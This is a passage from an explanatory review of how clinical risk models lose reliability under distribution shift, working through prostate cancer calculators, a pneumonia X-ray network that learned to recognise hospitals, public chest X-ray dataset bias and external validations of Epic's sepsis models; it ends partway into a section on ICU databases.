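# Reliability of clinical risk models when hospitals, imaging methods, readers, patients or years change

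## Risk models and the ways their inputs differ between settings

A clinical risk model is a formula or trained program that uses facts about a patient, called predictors, to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain disease now or will have an event, such as a heart attack or death, within a given time. The predictors may be a handful of numbers, such as age and a few laboratory values, or all the pixels of an X-ray. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each kind: a regression equation for the risk of a permanent stoma after surgery for an obstructing bowel cancer, and a neural network that predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from an electrocardiogram that shows a normal rhythm.

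When developers fit a model to patient records, the model reflects the peculiarities of those patients and of the people and machines that examined them. Another hospital, or the same hospital five years later, will measure and record the same predictors a little differently. Any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. The standard way to find out whether a shift matters is external validation, in which researchers test the unchanged model on patients from a place or period that the developers did not use.

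### One man's route from blood test to score

Prostate cancer offers a model small enough to work by hand. Doctors who suspect the disease measure prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, and feel the prostate with a finger. They also order an MRI scan, on which a radiologist measures the size of the gland and grades any suspicious area from 1 to 5 on a scale called PI-RADS. A biopsy then settles the matter. Many men go through it for nothing, so several groups have built calculators to pick out those who could skip it. Grießner, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *External Validation of MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Risk Calculators*, print the formula of one, which a group led by Radtke developed:

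log-odds of significant cancer = −4.572 + 0.550 × ln(PSA) − 0.020 × volume + 0.034 × age + 0.712 (if the finger examination is suspicious) + PI-RADS term

The PI-RADS term is 0, 0.299, 1.198, 1.841 or 3.094 for grades 1 to 5, respectively. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, so a log-odds of L corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L).

Suppose a man of 65 has a PSA of 5.6 ng/mL, a prostate of 52 mL, nothing suspicious on digital rectal examination and a PI-RADS grade of 4. His log-odds are −4.572 + 0.948 − 1.040 + 2.210 + 1.841 = −0.613, which gives a risk of 35%. The age and the rectal examination result are invented, but the scan is real. It is one of ten that radiologists across Sweden read for *An online national quality assessment survey of prostate MRI reading* (Wallström, Thimansson and colleagues, 2024).

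The reader is the largest source of variation in this man's score. Three experts agreed on a volume of 52 mL. The surveyed radiologists, who all used the same formula (width × height × depth × π/6), got volumes from 40 to 107 mL, which give risks of 41% and 15% respectively. Of the 45 who graded the scan, 33 chose PI-RADS 4 like the experts, 11 chose 5 and one chose 3. Grade 5 raises the risk to 65% and grade 3 lowers it to 22%. A urologist who biopsies above 20% would biopsy this man or not depending on who measured the gland.

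The laboratory's equipment matters less here. Kaufmann, Pellegrino and colleagues (2024), in *Interassay Variability and Clinical Implications of Five Different Prostate-specific Antigen Assays*, ran blood from 76 men through five commercial PSA tests. Compared with the Roche test, Beckman's read 20.7% lower on average and Brahms's 9.6% higher. If this man's PSA of 5.6 came from the Roche test, his estimated risk would be about 32% with Beckman's and 36% with Brahms's. The change is small because the formula takes the logarithm of PSA, which dampens differences between tests. A rule that biopsies every man above a fixed PSA value lacks this damping. Around the common cut-offs, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the choice of test changed sensitivity by up to 14 percentage points and specificity by up to 20.

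Radiologists at different hospitals also grade scans differently. *A Comparison of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Assessment and Biopsy Outcomes* compares two regional testing programmes in Sweden. Among 50-year-old men, radiologists gave grade 4 to 18% in Skåne and 5.3% in Västra Götaland. When central reviewers reread the scans, the figures were 7.6% and 7.8%, so the difference came from the readers rather than the men. The Radtke formula would add the same 1.841 for a grade 4 in either region, but the cancer risk associated with that grade can vary widely. The review *Targeted biopsy with or without systematic biopsy in PI-RADS-stratified prostate biopsy* cites multicentre work in which the share of PI-RADS 4 men with significant cancer ranged from 23% at one centre to 68% at another.

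Patient selection affects a dataset before anyone takes a measurement. The men whom Grießner and colleagues studied in Salzburg had all had an MRI and then a biopsy, and the MRI had often helped to decide on the biopsy. None had a PI-RADS grade of 2. Significant cancer was found in 55 of the 144 men with no previous biopsy, but this is the rate among men whose doctors were already concerned. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the same effect in dermatology, where doctors biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsy-confirmed diagnoses misrepresents moles in general. Software can also exclude patients. The online version of a rival calculator, by a group led by Alberts, did not accept 50 of the 164 Salzburg men with a usable biopsy result, 43 of them because of their age.

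A measurement's meaning can change over time even when its unit stays the same. The PSA threshold of 4 dates from 1986 and was based on the first manufacturer's test. In 1999 the World Health Organization introduced reference standards, and recalibrating to them typically lowered readings by 20 to 25%, as Kaufmann and colleagues recount. A model built on PSA values from before the change would underestimate the risk of a man whose laboratory had since recalibrated.

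### Three kinds of shift

X denotes a patient's predictors and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 if the patient has the condition. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of predictors and outcome occurs in a given hospital. One way to calculate it is to multiply the frequency of each set of predictors by the share of patients with those predictors who have or do not have the condition.

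P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

The factor P(Y|X) is the thing a risk model estimates. One can equally start from the outcome, and ask how common the condition is and how the predictors look in people with and without it:

P(X,Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which parts of the data distribution change. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), does not. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the logic of diagnosis unchanged. Clinicians would call this a change in case mix.

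In prevalence shift, also called label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. During an outbreak, for example, more patients have the disease, but their findings are the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the risk for any given set of findings then rises, so a model developed before the outbreak will underestimate it. A simple formula corrects this if the new prevalence is known. Clinicians often count prevalence shift as part of case mix too, because a referral centre sees both sicker people and more disease.

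Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) that a change in prevalence does not explain. In clinical work, it often comes from a change in how people label the outcome. For example, doctors following a new guideline may give a different diagnosis for the same findings. Castro and colleagues call the imaging version annotation shift, and mention centres that use slightly different grading scales or have trainees label images instead of senior radiologists. They see no clear solution other than relabelling some of the data.

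Acquisition shift, meaning a new scanner or protocol, fits this scheme badly. Castro and colleagues handle it by adding a variable Z for the patient's real anatomy, which the image X only measures. A new scanner changes P(X|Z) but not the anatomy. Other papers classify scanner changes as covariate shift, including *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026). That is right only if patients with the same image have the same risk whichever machine produced it, which is often not the case, as the worked example below shows.

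### Ranking, calibration and the operating point

Discrimination is how well a model's scores rank patients. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as Van Calster and colleagues illustrate with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women recruited after it was developed. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then get a risk below 1% and be advised against the more extensive operation.

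Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed outcomes. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio, the number of patients who had the condition divided by the sum of all patients' predicted probabilities. For ADNEX it was 1.23, which means there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the log-odds scale. It is the constant that one would have to add to every patient's log-odds to make the average prediction match the observed rate, and for ADNEX it was 0.81. The calibration slope measures whether predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly. A slope below 1 means that high risks are predicted too high and low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means that predictions are too close to the average. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is close to 1.

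The operating point is the threshold above which the model's output triggers an action. Van Calster and colleagues argue that it should be based on the medical consequences of each kind of error rather than on the statistically optimal cutoff. Using a 10% threshold for extensive ovarian surgery means accepting that up to nine women will have it unnecessarily for each woman who needs it. At that threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of 434 cancers and 164 benign tumours. Clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

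In the Salzburg study, two calculators ranked men about equally well but were miscalibrated in opposite directions. Among the 97 men who qualified for both, the AUROC was 0.774 for Radtke's calculator and 0.768 for Alberts's. Significant cancer was present in 35.1% of the men, but Radtke's calculator predicted 48.2% on average and Alberts's 18.0%. The O:E ratios were 0.727 and 1.944, and the calibration intercepts were −0.657 and 1.097, respectively. At a biopsy threshold of 20%, Radtke's calculator would have spared 7 men a biopsy, none of whom had significant cancer, while Alberts's would have spared 64, of whom 12 had it.

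The sample of 97 men is small, and the confidence intervals on the two slopes (1.217 and 0.987) are wide, but the calculators erred in the same directions in the cohort of *Prostate cancer risk assessment and avoidance of prostate biopsies*. There, an earlier version of Radtke's formula predicted 1.69 times as many significant cancers as occurred. The MRI calculator from the Rotterdam screening study, which belongs to the same family as Alberts's, predicted 0.48 times as many. Adjusting only the intercept brought both ratios within 2% of 1. The same adjustment in Salzburg would lower the 65-year-old's predicted risk from 35% to about 22%.

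Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the causal direction between predictors (X) and outcome (Y) determines whether a model's discrimination or its calibration stays the same when the mix of patients changes. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, depends on P(X|Y), and calibration depends on P(Y|X). In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings, so a new mix of patients changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). AUROC should therefore stay the same while calibration changes. In prognosis, the predictors come before the event and help cause it, so a new mix changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Calibration should then stay the same, while AUROC changes because patients with similar risks are harder to rank than patients with very different risks.

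Van Amsterdam tested this on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models, comparing each AUROC with the original one. The variance of the change was about eight times larger for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures, so the calibration half of the theory went untested. Real models also mix the two directions. For example, the Radtke formula combines age, which comes before the cancer, with PSA and the MRI grade, which the cancer raises, so neither guarantee covers it.

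The theory also guarantees nothing when P(Y|X) itself changes. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. Although these are prognostic models, their discrimination held while their calibration worsened, because both the rate of the injury and its relation to the predictors had changed.

### A scanner that adds 0.4 to every score

Suppose a model gives each scan a score, and healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of healthy patients. The hospital then installs a new scanner whose images raise every patient's score by 0.4. A healthy patient now crosses the threshold by scoring 1.24 standard deviations above the new healthy average, so the false positive rate more than doubles, to about 10.7%. The AUROC stays the same because adding the same number to every score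 doesn't change how patients rank.

Suppose the scores of sick patients have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the old scanner, and one patient in 100 is sick. The AUROC is 0.92 on both scanners. Among 10,000 patients, the model flags 500 healthy people and 64 of the 100 sick people on the old scanner, and 1,064 healthy people and 78 sick people on the new one. The hospital could have caught the 14 extra cases on the old scanner by lowering its threshold to 1.24, so they don't show that the model has become better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. About one flagged patient in nine is sick on the old scanner, compared with about one in fifteen on the new one.

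With these two distributions, each extra point of score adds 2 to the log-odds of disease, so the offset raises everyone's predicted log-odds by 0.8. The calibration intercept becomes −0.8 and the slope stays at 1. A score of 1.64 corresponded to a 3.5% risk on the old scanner but corresponds to 1.6% on the new one. P(Y|X) has changed even though the patients have not, so this is not covariate shift.

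A real scanner can move the scores of sick and healthy patients by different amounts, and then the AUROC changes too. But this change can be too small to be a useful warning. If each of the two scanners in the example imaged half of the patients, the pooled AUROC would fall from 0.921 to 0.917, and few hospitals would notice.

### Why the outcomes come late

Hospitals seldom know right away which patients are healthy. If they did, they would catch the offset within weeks by counting false alarms. Castro and colleagues point out that scans arriving after a model goes into service come without confirmed diagnoses, which makes the model's performance hard or impossible to assess.

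Checking a ten-year risk prediction takes at least ten years, and developing the model also requires patients diagnosed long ago. If survival has improved since then, the model will overestimate the risk of death for new patients, as *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* explains. The paper's remedy is to keep the predictors' effects estimated from the full dataset and re-estimate only the baseline risk from a recent period.

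In diagnosis, doctors confirm outcomes only for the patients they test. A man whom the prostate calculator puts below the threshold has no biopsy, and any cancer he has may take years to become apparent. Expert labelling also costs money. Using a model can also distort the data needed to evaluate it. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents the event, the correct warning is recorded as a false alarm. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, mentions the option of keeping a group of patients untreated for comparison, and the ethical, legal and practical limits on doing so. It also describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports as stand-in outcomes, which is faster but introduces extraction errors.

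Many methods therefore monitor the predictors and scores instead of outcomes. In the example above, the hospital would immediately see the share of all patients flagged jump from 5.6% to 11.4%, but it could not tell why. On the old scanner, a rise in the disease from 1% of patients to about 11% would have produced the same jump. If the new scanner is the cause, the right response is to subtract 0.4 from the scores, but if the disease has become more common, it is to raise everyone's predicted risk. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction meant for prevalence can badly damage calibration if the real cause is a change in the images.

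Experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues suggest that comparing image features can reveal scanner changes that are hard to detect from a model's outputs. With 250 mammography examinations, a test that compared the model's outputs with earlier outputs detected a change in the mix of scanners in only 25% of trials. Tests that compared image features extracted by a separate neural network detected it in at least 80%, unless that network was untrained, with random weights. The output test was better at detecting changes in prevalence, and the researchers use both. When either test detects a shift, they estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resample the older data to match it, and check whether the images still differ. If they do, more than prevalence has changed.

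## A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Image features that can reveal a new scanner can also mislead a risk model during training. A neural network trained to detect a disease on X-rays receives only pixels and diagnoses, and it will use any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the diagnosis. When one hospital has far more sick patients than another, the marks each hospital leaves on its images correlate with the diagnosis too. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this effect in pneumonia-detection networks in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

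The study used 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three US hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Much of the gap came from differences between the patients. Most Mount Sinai images were taken with portable machines and showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling also contributed, because the software that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

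The researchers trained the same kind of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. They kept a fifth of the patients at those two hospitals for testing, and used the Indiana images only as an external test. The AUROCs were:

| Trained on | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both test sets together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
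| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did clearly worse at the other large hospital. Their losses in Indiana were not statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to detect a modest loss. The network trained on both hospitals scored by far the highest, at 0.931, but dropped to 0.815 in Indiana.

### What the network gains by recognising the site

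The 0.931 in the table is strange because the same network did no better on either hospital's images alone than a network trained only on that hospital. Its advantage appears only when the images from both hospitals are ranked together.

By Bayes' rule, a patient's log-odds of pneumonia are the log-odds of the local prevalence plus a term for what the image shows. The prevalence term is −0.65 at Mount Sinai and −4.41 at NIH. A network that can tell the hospitals apart therefore improves its predictions by adding about 3.75 to the log-odds for every Mount Sinai image, which multiplies the odds by 43. This doesn't change how patients rank within Mount Sinai, so the AUROC there stays the same. But when patients from both hospitals are ranked together, it moves most of the pneumonia cases above most of the patients without pneumonia.

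In the combined Mount Sinai and NIH collections, the hospital alone predicts pneumonia fairly well. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without. A program that scored every Mount Sinai image 1 and every NIH image 0 would have an AUROC of about 0.86, because the AUROC of a two-valued score is the average of those two shares. Zech and colleagues ranked the test images by the pneumonia prevalence at each hospital, ignoring the pixels, and got an AUROC of 0.861. None of their networks ranked patients that well within a single hospital.

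So the pooled network did not really get worse in Indiana. Its AUC of 0.815 there was slightly higher than at either training hospital, and the 0.931 on the mixed test set overstated its performance at each hospital. The same pattern appears when the threshold is set on each test set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases. The network then cleared 71% of the pneumonia-free images in the mixed set, but only 23% in Indiana and 23% on the NIH images alone.

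To test whether a network could recognise the hospital, the researchers trained one to do only that. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into a 7 × 7 grid, an average of 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that subtle differences in acquisition, image processing and file compression made this possible.

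The problem also occurs within a single hospital. Another network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The researchers later worked out that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so knowing which machine took an image changes the log-odds of pneumonia by about 0.36. This is a tenth of the difference between the hospitals, but it still gives information about risk that does not come from the patient's lungs.

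Radiologists also expect more pneumonia in ward patients than in walk-in patients, and using this pattern makes predictions more accurate as long as it holds locally. But if the hospital moves the ward's machine to an outpatient clinic, or another hospital buys the software, the network adds the wrong constant, and nothing in its output shows the error.

### Changing the prevalence on purpose

Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network used the hospital's identity to make predictions, since another network's ability to identify the hospital does not prove that it did. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

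| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia is equally common at the training hospitals, knowing the hospital does not help rank patients, and the network's internal and external results agree. With the most extreme difference in prevalence, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76, and the network scores far higher internally than the balanced one but lower in Indiana. A developer who chose among these five networks by internal AUROC would pick the one that did worst in Indiana. Each Indiana score is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, but all four unbalanced networks scored lower there than the balanced one.

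This is better evidence about pooling than the original three networks provide. Of those three, the pooled network had the highest AUROC in Indiana, but its confidence interval (0.745 to 0.885) overlaps widely with those of the single-hospital networks, so it is unclear whether the extra hospital helped. Pooling certainly raised the internal AUROC, but by an amount that would not carry over to an outside hospital.

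### The same signal in public datasets

Most research on chest X-rays now relies on four public collections: ChestX-ray14 (the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used), CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and PadChest from Spain. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal images from each, converted them to the same format and size, cropped them to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where markers tend to sit. A network still identified the right collection 99.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 99.0% when everything but the heart, the lungs and their main vessels was removed, and above 93% when the cropped images were shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

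Only shuffling the individual pixels lowered the score sharply, to 62.5%. Shuffling leaves just the mix of bright and dark, so that mix alone is quite informative. Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture matter far more than anatomy. But thin outlines of the organs, with no texture, still gave a score of 88.6%, and the lungs filled more of the frame in PadChest than in the other collections. The patients' build or the way staff positioned them must also carry some of the signal.

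The four collections were also processed differently before release, so a network that tells them apart may be detecting file handling rather than hospitals. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports a test within a single collection, where that is less likely. A simple linear classifier used the internal summaries of each X-ray produced by networks pretrained on many medical images. It correctly identified the scanner's manufacturer (out of 15) for 85.7% of images and the institution (out of 37) for 46.6%.

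It is less clear how much accuracy models lose between these collections. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each collection and tested them on all four, using six labels. DenseNet-161 had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 on images from the collection it was trained on. When trained on MIMIC-CXR, it scored between 0.48 and 0.50 on the other three, which is no better than chance. Thresholds transferred even less well. A network trained on ChestX-ray14, with its thresholds fixed on that collection, caught 99.9% of the findings in MIMIC-CXR but correctly cleared only 0.1% of the images without them.

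In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) took networks that Meta had pretrained on very large numbers of web photographs, trained them further on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. At the higher of two image resolutions, AUROC fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points out of 100. The best network scored 80.7 on CheXpert, compared with 50 to 58 for Rafferty and Rajan's MIMIC-trained networks.

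The huge pretraining collections do not explain this, because networks in the same experiment that started from ImageNet, a much smaller and older set of labelled photographs, lost just as little. Training data may be part of the reason. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on 153,255 MIMIC-CXR images, while Rafferty and Rajan cut the collection to 35,892, including the test images, to balance the labels. Rafferty and Rajan also ran each design with a single random seed, and their results vary widely. From MIMIC-CXR to PadChest, one design scored 0.860 and a closely related one scored 0.485. That gap is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the pair of datasets matters more than the network. A careful developer can probably expect to lose a few points of AUROC between these collections rather than thirty.

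The baseline for the small losses is unclear. The paper describes it as the score on MIMIC-CXR's own test images, but the same network has a baseline of 79.3 in one comparison and 83.3 in the other. This difference would make more sense if each baseline came from a network trained on the target collection. All the external results also measure ranking, so they do not show whether a threshold chosen in Boston would work at Stanford.

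### Remedies and where they failed

The most direct remedy is to remove information about the hospital from what the network learns. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) does this by alternately training two networks. An adversary learns to detect a known nuisance variable, and the pneumonia classifier learns to fool the adversary while still predicting pneumonia. The method needs no images from the hospital that will use the model. *Learning Invariant Feature Representation to Improve Generalization across Chest X-ray Datasets* (Ghimire, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) reported that a similar method improved pneumonia classification on a new dataset.

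The adversary worked less well in a later paper, *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026). A simple classifier using the network's features could tell NIH images from CheXpert images 98.9% of the time without the adversary and 85.0% of the time with it, still far above the 50% expected from guessing. Pneumonia AUROC on the test collection fell from 0.780 to 0.724 with the adversary, but varied so much between three training runs that the change may be noise. The test was also weaker than it looks, because the supposedly unseen hospital was the RSNA pneumonia collection, whose images come from the NIH. AUROC rose on CheXpert, but the test set there had only eight pneumonia cases.

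Removing more of the hospital signal may not improve diagnosis further. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) describes an experiment on microscope slides of stomach tissue. Subtracting each hospital's average from its slides' features cut a classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital from 91% to 71%. A more thorough method cut it to below 60% but did not improve diagnosis further. Subtracting the average also requires slides from the new hospital, so it is a mild form of adaptation.

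A network can encode which hospital an image came from without relying on that information for diagnosis. Classifiers tell MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 apart almost perfectly, yet the networks of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues lost little performance when moved between them. Each of those networks was trained on one collection, so it could not learn to link a collection to a higher rate of disease. Information about the hospital becomes dangerous when the training data links it to the diagnosis, as happens when hospitals with different prevalence are mixed.

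Training on more hospitals is therefore a risky way to fix the problem. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on one of the four public collections with networks trained on two. The researchers divided the test images into sick and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals and measured accuracy in the worst-performing of these four groups. Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, even though the test included images from that hospital. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the rest. Pneumonia results worsened most, while results for an enlarged heart, which is easier to see, almost always improved. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies more on the hospital when the disease itself is hard to spot.

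Discarding images until the hospitals had equal prevalence often helped in Compton and colleagues' experiments, but in some settings the balanced network did worse than one trained on a single hospital or on the unbalanced pair. Their measure, worst-group accuracy, depends on the classification threshold. Its median for pneumonia was only 0.16, so many of these networks missed most of the cases in some group, and a lower threshold might have changed the comparison.

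Pretraining on pooled images without their diagnoses avoids this problem in principle, because there is no disease label for the network to predict from the hospital. Bouaziz and Chebouba pretrained a network this way on NIH and CheXpert images, then trained it on NIH diagnoses. AUROC on the RSNA images rose from 0.674 to 0.780, a larger and steadier gain than any from the adversary, though the same doubt about the test collection applies.

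Testing on hospitals that contributed no training data is the only remedy that would have shown that the 0.931 was misleading. But outside collections may contain few cases, as Indiana's did, and their labels may be wrong. When two radiologists reviewed 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert for Rafferty and Rajan, they agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels, and with fewer than half of the pneumonia labels. Some of the drop in performance between collections may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as disease.

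External testing also cannot catch a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that many NIH images labelled with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that detects tubes could rank patients well at any hospital that treats the condition the same way. In an emergency department, it would miss the patients who still need a diagnosis, because they do not have a tube yet.

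## Sepsis prediction moved between intensive care units

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and patients who get antibiotics early are more likely to survive. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that estimated the risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Its predictors included antibiotic orders, which, like a chest tube on an X-ray, show that a doctor has already acted.

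In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's model on nearly 40,000 stays in their own hospital. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The alarm went off for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, so a model could score well by predicting what clinicians had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

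Later tests of this first version showed hardly better results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754. The heterogeneity index is 99.7%, so almost all the variation between sites reflects real differences rather than chance. One of the three studies covered nine hospitals in a single network. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

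### Epic's second model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 emergency visits and admissions at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. The study used a single definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires signs that doctors suspected infection (a body-fluid culture and antibiotics) and a rise of at least two points on a score of organ failure.

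| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site, where the first scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. But a score of 30 means different things at different sites, even after local tuning, because it is above Michigan's threshold of 14 and below Emory's threshold of 37. Michigan misses 40% of cases at its own threshold and would miss more at Emory's. Michigan's figures also leave out 30% of its sepsis patients, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, and these patients met the definition before then.

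Because all four systems tuned the model, the study can't show how much the tuning helped. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the untuned version at three hospitals near Boston, in the middle of the range for the tuned versions. The two studies' patients differ too much for this result to show that tuning is useless.

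Tuttle and colleagues also found that the AUROC depends heavily on what counts as one prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. To get 0.86, they used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and each other patient's highest score during the whole stay. They then tested the model at each hour, taking every patient's highest score from the last two hours and checking whether sepsis followed within eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

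The hourly test compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time. At these hospitals, 72% of sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, and the model raised far more alerts in the first two hours than later. A test that combines all hours may therefore reward the model for scoring new arrivals higher, much as the pooled pneumonia network gained from distinguishing between two hospitals. This could explain part of the gap between 0.62 and the 0.84 that *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reported for individual predictions with the same eight-hour window.

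Dutta and colleagues trained the second version on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, then ran it on 198,494 later visits without showing clinicians the scores. They evaluated the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 with a version of the definition Medicare uses to judge hospital quality, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.85 with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. Changing only the definition therefore changed the AUROC by up to 0.09, which makes Singh's explanation of the 2021 result more plausible.

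Calibration was poor. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, was 0.05 for Sepsis-3, the lowest of the three definitions. Only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, so this error exceeded the average patient's risk.

The model also ranked patients less accurately in units with sicker patients. With the eight-hour window, its AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Patients in intensive care have more similar risks, which makes them harder to rank.

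### Three databases and 48 measurements

Intensive care units record more data than any other part of a hospital, and several have released theirs for research. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) used three of these collections, with 216,536 adult stays in all. HiRID has 29,698 stays from the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, and sepsis developed in 6.3% of them. MIMIC-IV has 63,425 stays from one hospital in Boston, and sepsis developed in 5.2%. eICU has 123,413 stays from multiple US hospitals, and sepsis developed in 4.6%.

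The researchers converted the three databases to a common format. Each patient had up to 48 measurements that could change from hour to hour during the first week: seven vital signs, 39 laboratory tests, urine output and the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathed. To see how differently these measurements were distributed in each pair of databases, the researchers reduced each measurement in each stay to its mean, variance, minimum and maximum, and compared these summaries in two ways.

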